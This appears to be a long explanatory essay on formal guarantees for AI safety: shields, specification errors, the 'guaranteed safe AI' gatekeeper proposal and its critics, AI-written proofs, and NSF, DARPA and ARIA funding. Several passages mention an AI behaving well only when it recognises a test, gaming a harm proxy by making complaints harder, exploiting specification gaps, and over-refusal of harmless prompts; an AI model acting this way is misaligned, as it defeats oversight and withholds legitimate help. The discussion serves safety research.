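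Some faulty programs passed verification. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list but always returns the first. A verifier would correctly prove that it meets the specification "the result is in the list", which is too weak to reveal the fault, or "the result is the first number", which copies the fault. More elaborate prompting did not fully solve the problem. A method that reasoned about the programs in ordinary language predicted which were faulty better than the formal specifications did.

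### Can people catch the errors?

People are not good at checking specifications, which makes human review a weak safeguard. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether specifications written in signal temporal logic would guarantee that a team won a simple game of capture the flag. They were right 45 per cent of the time. Approving every specification would have scored about 50 per cent, because half were valid. Participants tended to approve, and when a specification allowed the team to lose, they were wrong more often than right.

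People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Presenting the rules as English text or a decision tree made no significant difference. A later study, *STL* (Hurley et al., 2024), measured 65 per cent accuracy, and neither active learning nor feedback improved it significantly. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* found that even experts made mistakes.

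Correcting a formula is easier than noticing that it is wrong. In the spacecraft study, people used a diagram of each requirement's structure to fix all 13 remaining errors within ten minutes. Language models may help people find errors. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026), which studied a different kind of specification, found that the models could flag likely errors for people to review but were unreliable for making the final decision.

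Testing the specification on examples is a more dependable check. Wang and colleagues ran each specification on up to 40 test cases, including some where the program gave a wrong answer, and recorded whether the specification rejected those. Engineers could do the same with traces they have labelled as allowed or forbidden. A single trace with an override under condition e would expose the faulty formula above. This method only covers situations someone thinks to include.

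### When the software differs from the proof

The proof may also describe software that differs from what runs, as the backdoors based on rounding showed. A bug in the verifier may make the proof wrong, though proofs that can be checked separately reduce this risk.

The shield's guarantee also depends on the code around it. In the mine, one function turns sensor readings into facts such as "high water", and another turns the agent's actions into "pump on" or "pump off". The shield's proof assumes that both functions are correct, so engineers have to test or verify them separately.

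### Are explicit premises an advantage?

Defenders of formal methods reply that engineers can test and audit an explicit assumption, but have nothing comparable to inspect when a system has only a trained tendency to behave safely. Georgescu and colleagues make a version of this argument. Their software records which assumption failed and which rules it changed, so a person can review the changes.

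The mine experiment supports the argument only in part. The fixed shield had explicit premises and still failed as badly as CPO. But engineers could trace the shield's failure to one assumption that a checker could test at every step, whereas CPO had no such assumption to check. In Seaquest, however, CPO never ran out of oxygen, even after the change, because it had learned to be very cautious. It earned a reward of 20, compared with 59 for the adaptive shield. A trained tendency can therefore persist after a change that makes a proof no longer apply, though engineers would have to discover this by testing.

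Audits work better for some premises than for others. A program can continuously check a rule about single steps, and engineers can remeasure a camera's error rates when conditions change. People can inspect a specification, but this helps only if they understand it. Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers that claimed people could interpret formal specifications, and none had tested this on anyone but its authors.

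An audit can also miss an assumption that nobody wrote down. The drone's map does not state that cranes never appear, so an auditor could check every written assumption and still overlook the crane. Such gaps are easier to find in a model of a mine pump, which needs only a few assumptions, than in a model of how harm spreads through a society.

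## Could such guarantees cover general-purpose AI?

The mine pump needed two rules and a few assumptions, but a general-purpose AI that writes software, advises patients and places orders can affect the world in more ways than any engineer could list. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) nevertheless proposes giving such systems formal guarantees, an approach it calls guaranteed safe AI. Its 17 co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

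### Three parts and a gate

The proposal has the same parts as a shield, on a much larger scale:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and how uncertain that description is.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. It includes limits on risk that society should ideally set through public deliberation.
- A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model. This can be a proof that no violation is possible, an upper limit on its probability, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation.

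The AI proposes an output, such as a command, a plan or a program, which takes effect only if the verifier approves it. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann calls this kind of arrangement a "gatekeeper". Ammann co-wrote the 2024 proposal and directs a programme based on it at ARIA, a British public research funder. Dalrymple and colleagues add a monitor that looks for signs that the world model is wrong, and a backup system that can bring the machine to a safe state.

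Dalrymple and colleagues also give a rule for how errors in the model weaken a proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose an AI adjusts a power grid once an hour and ε is 1 in 10,000. A proof covering one day then holds with a probability of at least about 99.8 per cent, but for a proof covering a year this lower bound falls to about 42 per cent. They therefore suggest approving an AI for a limited time and verifying it again before renewal. Daily renewal would give operators regular chances to correct the model, but would not by itself reduce the risk over the whole year.

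### How strong is each part?

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The three scales are separate, so Level 3 in one column does not correspond to Level 3 in another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none; assumptions are implicit in the training data | none | no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | a trained black-box simulator | the intuitions of human judges | ad hoc tests |
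| 2 | learned models of cause and effect, tested against scientists' models | ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | a standard set of tests |
| 3 | models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | hand-written formal rules for limited properties | tests with randomized details |
| 4 | a model proved to be a sound simplification of physical laws | formal rules that use neural networks to recognize human concepts | an automated search for failures |
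| 5 | none, because the specification covers every possible world | formal rules made of parts that AI wrote and people audited | a search that also uses the AI's internal states |
| 6 | | hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | a search that would cover every input, given unlimited time |
| 7 | | everything people might want, in every context | the same, starting where failures seem most likely |
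| 8 | | | the same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | a sound limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at Level 8 or above. The rule "never hit the building" is a Level 3 specification, and the model checker that calculated the drone's 10 per cent crash risk is a Level 9 verifier. Written instructions that a second language model interprets are only a Level 2 specification. One system can combine several levels, for example with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser model of the people around it.

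### The case for a gatekeeper

The main argument for the proposal is that testing cannot provide enough assurance for powerful AI. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results also apply to deployment only if deployment resembles the tests. An AI that recognized a test could behave well only during the test, and widespread use of AI would create situations that no tester had seen.

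Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison supports using models more than it supports using proofs, because bridge engineers' calculations are estimates with safety margins.

With a gatekeeper, as with a shield, no one needs to understand how the AI makes its choices. A model of an AI's surroundings may be simpler than the AI, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be simpler in some domains and not in others.

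They also expect political benefits. Regulators and citizens could debate a written specification, and countries that distrust each other could check the same proof. Max Tegmark, a co-author of the paper, goes further in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. He argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as drugs without such bounds are.

### Can anyone model people and societies?

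Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the necessary world models are far out of reach. To predict precisely what a new virus would do, a verifier would have to simulate years of its activity in a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to set up such a simulation are also missing. Google researchers' map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly describes the biology required as "wildly past the state of the art".

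A reader replied to Dickson that the proposal addresses a narrower question, and the reader is partly right. Dalrymple and colleagues list "DNA synthesizers that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among the easier early projects. Such a machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, which requires no model of the body. But they also give the example of an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Dickson's objection applies to that version, because a list cannot include a virus that nobody has thought of.

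Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour as a range of possible actions instead of predicting one. The verifier must then show that the AI is safe whatever people do within that range, just as a shield allows for every possible gust. But a wide range leaves the AI with few permitted actions. For example, someone could post a chatbot's answer online, use it in a speech or email it to a stranger, and a verifier that had to rule out harm in every case might approve almost no answers.

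Dalrymple and colleagues also argue more generally that an AI that can reliably carry out dangerous plans must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That is plausible, but such a model might exist only inside the AI, where nobody could audit it. They also doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to interpret.

### Can anyone define harm?

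A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is hard to define precisely, because whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and warn that a measurable substitute for harm can fail once an AI starts optimizing for it. If the measure were the number of complaints, for example, an AI could improve its score by making it harder to complain. Dickson gives misinformation as another example, since even a genuine photograph can mislead people if shown out of context.

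One reply is to write the specification for the whole system instead of its parts. Engineers can formally define a collision, even though nobody can formally define what it means to recognize every pedestrian correctly. This works because a collision is a physical event, but misinformation has no equivalent event that engineers could specify.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using rules that are stricter than necessary, and AI tools that criticize draft specifications or find cases where two drafts disagree. They point out that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal specification of what the AI should do. But errors in the specification are especially serious for a gatekeeper, because a capable AI searching for outputs that pass the check may find those that the specification permits by mistake.

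### Do proofs about software cover its effects?

Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to show that internal bugs would not make the lander's software fail, but this guarantee did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to 40 per cent.

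The proposal requires the world model to cover the physical effects too. This is a good answer where engineers have suitable equations. For example, the proofs about neural controllers for quadrotors and cars cover the machine's motion as well as the network's output, though only for short periods and within simplified models.

Dickson also asks how users could know that a proof describes the system they are using. If it is a chatbot on a distant server, they cannot check. Dalrymple and colleagues propose building systems from hardware that reveals tampering. Two years later, Ammann still said the problem needed further work.

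Hatfield-Dodds welcomes formally verified software but argues that it cannot replace work on AI safety and would be uncompetitive as a substitute for generally capable AI. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost of guarantees to fall over time because developers could reuse specifications and verification methods for new systems. They also recommend using their approach alongside testing.

### AI now writes the proofs

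In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proofs require a great deal of specialist labour, even for simple software, and suggested that AI could do much of it. AI systems now do this. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of the proof language Lean.

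Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported proofs about 123 open-source software libraries. Claude wrote the proofs in a project with the company Theorem. They run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

The libraries belong to Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which feeds programs many varied inputs to find ones that make them fail. These fuzz tests can try only a small share of the possible inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Anthropic restated the expected outcomes of 239 of these tests as properties of the compiled programs, and Claude proved those properties for every input smaller than 64 megabytes. For each such input, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error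 or the failure of an assertion (a check that programmers write into the code).

These proofs apply to single-threaded programs on a model of a RISC-V processor, with modelled Linux behaviour and a fixed memory budget. They do not rule out other bugs in the libraries. A library that unpacked every file with the wrong contents could still meet the requirement, unless an assertion checked the contents. Claude patched some of the bugs it found, so some proofs apply only to the corrected code.

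Other AI-written proofs cover more demanding properties. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used a team of AI agents at Google DeepMind to verify the reference software for the Signal messaging protocol. The agents proved properties including forward secrecy, which means that stealing a user's current keys does not expose earlier messages. They wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rely on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust.

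Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a small checker rejects invalid proofs, so nobody has to trust the AI that writes them, just as nobody has to trust the learner that proposes a certificate. A valid proof can still rest on a false premise, and Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specification and modelling are now the bottleneck. Their company sells formal verification, but Ammann also writes that trust increasingly rests on specifications and assumptions.

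*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) shows that a program can pass verification without being proved to give the right answer. The study reproduced an earlier method in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On 164 short tasks, with ten attempts each, the verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs. But 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs did not state what the result should be, so the verifier had confirmed only basic properties, such as that the program finishes.

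Only 1.9 per cent of the accepted programs linked the proof to a definition in a specification, partly because the example prompt in the original method did not include such a link. The researchers' method requires the link, yet 11.5 and 14.8 per cent of its verified programs failed hidden tests on two other benchmarks. Weak or incorrect specifications are a likely cause, although errors in the tests or tools could explain some failures.

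### Bounded domains and the ambitious claim

Making proofs easier to produce helps most where a good model of the system already exists. Processor designers define what each instruction does, so a model of a processor can be very accurate. A power grid is harder to model, but engineers know its equations and can measure the results. People affect the grid mainly through how much electricity they use, and a model can allow for a range of demand.

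Ammann names grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trial design as areas where quantitative guarantees could be valuable. In the more automated applications, engineers would certify a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller as one system. This modest version of guaranteed safe AI extends methods that already work on smaller problems, but Ammann presents these applications as goals, with cybersecurity as the starting point.

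The ambitious version of these guarantees would put a gatekeeper around a general-purpose AI, whatever task it takes on. Dalrymple and colleagues' more ambitious examples include household robots, medical diagnosis and an AI that stabilizes the climate. The main obstacle for tasks like these is modelling and specification, not proof. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but saw much less evidence that it would help with modelling and specification. The work on the libraries and Signal supports the expectation about proofs but hardly tests whether AI can help with the rest, because neither project needed a model of human bodies or societies.

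A gatekeeper for all powerful AI would also require international cooperation, since developers could otherwise avoid using one by working where it wasn't required. ARIA's programme originally aimed to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. In May 2026, Ammann wrote that timely international consensus had become less likely, and that the programme would focus on making society more resilient instead.

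## How does public research funding shape this work?

ARIA is one of several public agencies that fund research on formal guarantees, and its retreat from the gatekeeper campaign shows how quickly a funder can change direction. Agencies also influence research less visibly, by deciding who may apply, what counts as evidence of safety and what each project must deliver. Two American agencies have run programmes in this field. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds basic research, mostly at universities, and DARPA develops experimental technology for the military.

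### What NSF counted as evidence

In February 2023, NSF invited proposals for research on safe "learning-enabled systems", meaning systems with machine-learned parts. Its partners were Open Philanthropy, which recommends charitable grants, and the foundation Good Ventures. In the call for proposals, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the agency planned to spend $20 million in two annual rounds. "Foundation" projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger "Synergy" projects up to $1.5 million over four. Every proposal had to:

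- explain in plain English what safety meant for the complete system, as a mathematical statement or an empirical measure
- name the assumptions about the environment on which that safety depended
- offer a technique, at least partly supported by software, for establishing how far the system met the requirement
- test the technique rigorously in simulation, in prototypes and with actual learning-enabled systems

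NSF's policy was to return without review any proposal that lacked a safety plan or a validation plan. Synergy projects also had to include experiments on an actual system.

Because applicants had to state their assumptions, NSF's rules came close to requiring the kind of conditional guarantee that a shield or certificate provides. But NSF warned that verifying safety for every possible input might be impossible, and it also accepted guarantees based on data generated systematically under realistic but suitably pessimistic conditions. A conformal bound on a monitor's errors could therefore qualify, as could a formal proof.

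Only US universities and non-profit research organizations could apply for the NSF funding. NSF ruled out projects that would improve safety only as a by-product of better accuracy, and projects on defending systems against attackers.

Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, a quarter of the planned total. The two philanthropies could observe the review process and see anonymous reviews, but NSF alone chose the winners, so any influence they had was more likely on the choice of topic. The call's list of undesirable behaviour includes "competently achieving unintended objectives", a common worry about advanced AI, and Open Philanthropy made its grant as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. NSF may already have shared that concern.

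### From the call to the projects

NSF gave 11 projects a total of $10.9 million in the first round, or about $1 million each. The table groups them by main approach, although several would fit in more than one row.

| Main approach | Lead universities |
|---|---|
| Monitoring or intervening during operation | Princeton; Illinois and South Carolina; Pennsylvania and Berkeley; Wisconsin |
| Verification | Nebraska and Augusta; UCLA and Illinois |
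| Safe reinforcement learning | Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State; Pennsylvania |
| Stress testing | Virginia; Virginia Tech and Berkeley |
| Theory of generative AI safety | Harvard |

The Princeton project is the closest to a shield. Its researchers set out to build a supervisor that continuously monitors a robot and intervenes when safety requires it. The Illinois and South Carolina team planned a version of the Simplex architecture that can adapt to unexpected changes. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* describes the Nebraska and Augusta project's plan to combine yes-or-no safety verdicts with quantitative ones.

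The word "shield" does not appear in NSF's summaries of the 11 projects or in the titles of the 21 short talks by funded researchers listed in ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, the agenda of a February 2025 meeting at the University of Pennsylvania. This is partly because engineers who work with continuous motion tend to speak of filters and supervisors. But it also suggests that NSF mainly funded forms of monitoring and enforcement other than the shields that researchers compute from discrete models.

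The UCLA and Illinois project "Verifying and Enforcing Safety Constraints in AI-based Sequential Generation" produced work on both formal verification and language model refusals. In *Formal and Empirical Robustness of Control Systems and LLMs*, Hsieh (2025) explains that the team extended the verifier α,β-CROWN to functions other than ReLU networks, which made it more useful for control systems. Hsieh also presents a benchmark of 80,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, to measure how often language models refuse reasonable requests. Models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a correlation of 0.878. Shields involve the same trade-off between safety and permissiveness, but here no formal specification defines which requests are safe.

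Applicants could also interpret "end-to-end" safety quite freely. Mallon (2023) interviewed Nikolai Matni, a leader of the Pennsylvania and Berkeley project, in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*. Matni said that some people use the term for a guarantee about a whole system instead of its parts. His team applied it to the path from design to deployment. Their robot would recognize situations it had not met in training and collect data about them, which engineers would use to improve the next design. The team planned to test this on a four-legged robot in a search-and-rescue setting. NSF made experiments on an actual system a condition of review only for Synergy projects, and this was a Foundation project, so the team may well have planned robot tests regardless of the rules.

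The exclusion of research on attackers was hard to maintain. Hsieh's talk covered attacks that trick language models into unsafe answers, and Hanlin Zhang of Harvard spoke about why strong watermarks, hidden signals that identify AI-generated content, are impossible. Engineers can often separate accidents from attacks when they work on robots, but many of a chatbot's worst outputs occur because a user is trying to produce them.

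### The second round and the end of the call

NSF planned to spend another $10 million on the second round, which had a January 2024 deadline. One award gave Han Zhao and Tong Zhang at Illinois $800,000 to develop automatic measures of inconsistency and false information in language models' answers (Adams, 2024, *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*). The website CPS-VO lists two further awards, one for testing and repairing self-driving vehicles and one for combining two forms of machine learning safely. Both were due to run from October 2024 to September 2027.

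The 2025 meeting brought the funded researchers together with specialists in language models and machine-learning theory. Most of the funded researchers came from control theory, formal methods or the engineering of computer-controlled machines. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) proposes a broader research programme combining these fields with the study of how people interact with AI. It argues that government should fund this research because companies give safety lower priority, since it is hard to profit from.

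Many of the participants stood to benefit from public research funding, but the strength of the case for it does not depend on who makes it. The case is stronger for some kinds of safety than for others. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since produced very large proofs about widely used software, so companies sometimes pay for formal assurance. They have less obvious reasons to study how a rival's robot fails or to maintain a neutral benchmark.

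NSF's page for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* now marks the programme as archived, and NSF has not replaced it with an open call under the same name. Related work can still get funding through the agency's general programmes, where it competes with projects unrelated to safety. CPS-VO's *Rigorous Assumption Engineering for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes an award to the University of Florida that runs from June 2025 to May 2030. The project aims to discover the assumptions behind a learning system, test them, and help the system recover when one fails, which is the problem the shield in the flooded mine faced.

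### DARPA's demonstrations and shared tools

DARPA's programmes in this field have focused more on demonstrations. In High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which ran in the 2010s, teams used formal methods to protect vehicles from hackers. Ammann reports that verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a piloted helicopter. One of these components was seL4, the small core of an operating system.

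The original proof of seL4 dates from 2009, before HACMS began, so DARPA's main contribution to seL4 was to show that a proved system could survive attacks on a real vehicle. This demonstration made the result persuasive to people outside the field, and ARIA now cites it as a precedent. Proofs remained labor-intensive, however. In a call for proposals, Ammann estimates that verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years.

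Assured Autonomy had similar aims to HACMS, but dealt with vehicles that contain learned components rather than conventional software. DARPA (2020) argued that formal assurance for such vehicles lagged behind the technology because machine learning lacked the mathematical framework needed to guarantee correct behaviour. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* adds that existing methods assumed a system would stop learning once in use.

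DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme pursued "continual assurance". SRI's *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)*, which describes a project with $2.02 million in funding, defines this as provisional assurance at design time, which engineers then continually monitor, update and evaluate as the system and its surroundings change. The approach combines verification before use with monitoring during use. A team from Collins Aerospace, Stanford, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota worked on both. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the team's research included contracts between components, verification of learned components, automatically generated monitors, and enforcement methods for systems that keep learning.

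DARPA chose test problems involving military vehicles, but the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal describes the intended output as publicly available tools for both commercial and military engineers. Public release matters because engineers get little use from a theorem about a new verifier if they cannot run the verifier.

The neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, is a shared resource that has outlasted a single programme. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) acknowledges support from Assured Autonomy and from a later DARPA programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, which combines neural networks with logical reasoning. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues acknowledged only the later of these programmes, along with NSF, the US Air Force and the German Research Foundation. Two companies, SafeIntelligence and MathWorks,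 paid for the computing.

DARPA has also begun to fund research on language models. The University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award* describes a project with New York University on benchmarks for the models' robustness and accuracy. Like NSF's later awards, DARPA's funding now extends beyond machines with equations of motion to systems whose failures are harder to define formally.

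### ARIA cancels a competition

The Safeguarded AI programme that Ammann directs has a budget of £59 million, far more than NSF planned for its two rounds. In the original 2024 design, Technical Area 1 would create mathematical languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs. Technical Area 2 would develop AI that could use them, and Technical Area 3 would apply the results to fields such as energy networks and clinical trials.

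ARIA funded 22 projects on the theory alone. The recipients include universities in Italy and Estonia, a private company and two independent researchers, none of whom could have applied under NSF's rules. One project, led by Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham, concerns supermartingale certificates, which bound the probability of failure. Much of the rest is abstract mathematics about how to combine different kinds of models, which would have fitted poorly into a call that required experiments.

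The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* describes two of the nine teams in Technical Area 3. One planned to verify AI that manages business processes. The other, SAGEflex, aimed to use reinforcement learning to coordinate how electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries use the power grid. Its researchers said the industry was reluctant to adopt this method because it lacked safety guarantees.

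ARIA intended to give £18 million for Technical Area 2 to a single non-profit organization. It offered to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, but cancelled the competition shortly before the deadline.

In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained why ARIA stopped the funding round. He said that every leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, which was consistent with measurements by the evaluator METR. He now thought that many of the abilities ARIA wanted to pay for would soon arrive without its funding, and that he would probably reject every applicant. When he told ARIA's chief technology officer this, the officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed during a call soon afterwards.

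ARIA moved the £18 million to Technical Area 1, whose tools would now cover software, hardware and systems of several AI agents as well as physical machines. Dalrymple said the applications changed partly because ARIA needed to have an effect sooner, and feedback comes much faster in information technology. He also wanted tools that would help people oversee AI systems as those systems take on long research tasks. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, partly because AI is making sophisticated attacks available to more people. He also pointed to HACMS, whose former leader, Kathleen Fisher, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

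Ammann's thesis of May 2026 made the change permanent and renumbered the programme. "Technical Area 2" referred to machine learning in the 2024 design but now refers to applications, and Technical Area 3 no longer exists. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

### A contest between builders and attackers

The first call under the new plan offers £20 million, about a third of the programme's budget, for cybersecurity. In it, Ammann invites three to six "blue teams" to build important software components and prove their key security properties with the help of AI. Each team can receive about £2.5 million to £3.5 million. A separate "red team" gets £2 million to £3 million to try to break what they build.

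The work runs in eight-week cycles. The blue teams build and verify for six weeks, and the red team attacks for one. In the final week, the blue teams study the red team's report and choose a harder target. The first projects were due to start in September 2026.

The people who wrote a specification are poorly placed to notice what they forgot. NSF's rules left this problem mostly to the applicants, whereas ARIA's rules address it by barring the same organization from being both builder and attacker and by letting the red team watch the whole development process. A successful attack on a proved component would reveal a false premise in the proof. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because one week may not be enough to find a subtle gap.

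The new plan is a mixed result for research on learning systems. Most of the cybersecurity money will support AI-written proofs about conventional software rather than proofs about how AI systems behave. Ammann still lists neural controllers among the things the tools should eventually handle, and some of the theory projects concern them directly. But power grids and medical devices now come later in the plan, when the tools are more mature.

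### Would the research have happened anyway?

The effect of a funding programme is hard to separate from the effect of choosing capable researchers, because nobody can observe what they would have done without the money. Researchers had adapted shields to reinforcement learning by 2017, α,β-CROWN first won the verification competition in 2021, and Lars Lindemann and colleagues published their conformal monitor in 2022. NSF made its first awards under the 2023 call after all of these, so its programme cannot have created these methods, although earlier public grants may have helped. The programme could have extended them, and Lindemann and the developers of α,β-CROWN received some of its money.

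Papers usually name their funders in the acknowledgements, but this doesn't show what each grant achieved. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) credits two grants from a British research council and one each from ARIA, the French national research agency and the European Research Council. Attributing its ideas to any one of these five grants would be arbitrary.

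Funders are more likely to have influenced the work where they paid for something that individual researchers have little reason to provide. Few university groups would attack a helicopter's software at their own expense, and a competition benefits rival groups as much as the one that organizes it. Even in these cases the effect is uncertain, since companies now cover some of the competition's costs. Funders' rules about evidence probably have a smaller effect, because Matni's reading of "end-to-end" safety suggests that good applicants can fit such a rule to work they already want to do.

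A modest sum can still matter in a small field. Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) describes a private programme about the size of NSF's first round, in an area the funder considers underfunded. It divided the money among 27 projects, averaging about $370,000 each, little more than a third of NSF's average. Smaller grants let a funder try more ideas but make physical experiments harder to afford.

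Funders also have to choose between stability and speed. NSF's awards last three or four years, long enough to train a doctoral student, but a plan from 2023 may look dated by 2027. ARIA can redirect its money within weeks. That flexibility may have kept £18 million from going to work that AI companies were about to do themselves, but it hurt the teams that had spent months on proposals. Researchers who expect such reversals may hesitate to build a group around the next funding call.

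ARIA based its decision on one of its criteria for a programme, which is that the goal is unlikely to be reached without ARIA's intervention. Dalrymple concluded that the machine-learning work no longer met this criterion. He has since been proved right about writing proofs, but much less clearly about the world models and specifications that the original programme also needed.

The same criterion now applies to the cybersecurity call, because companies have also begun to verify important software. ARIA's contribution will be easier to defend if its teams verify components that companies neglect, or if the independent attacks reveal gaps that companies' own checks would miss.

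NSF could get better evidence about the effect of funding by comparing researchers who narrowly won an award with those who narrowly missed one, although two rounds of about ten awards would give only a rough answer. The finalists in ARIA's cancelled competition had detailed plans but no grant to carry them out, so their later work would show how much of the research went ahead without the £18 million.
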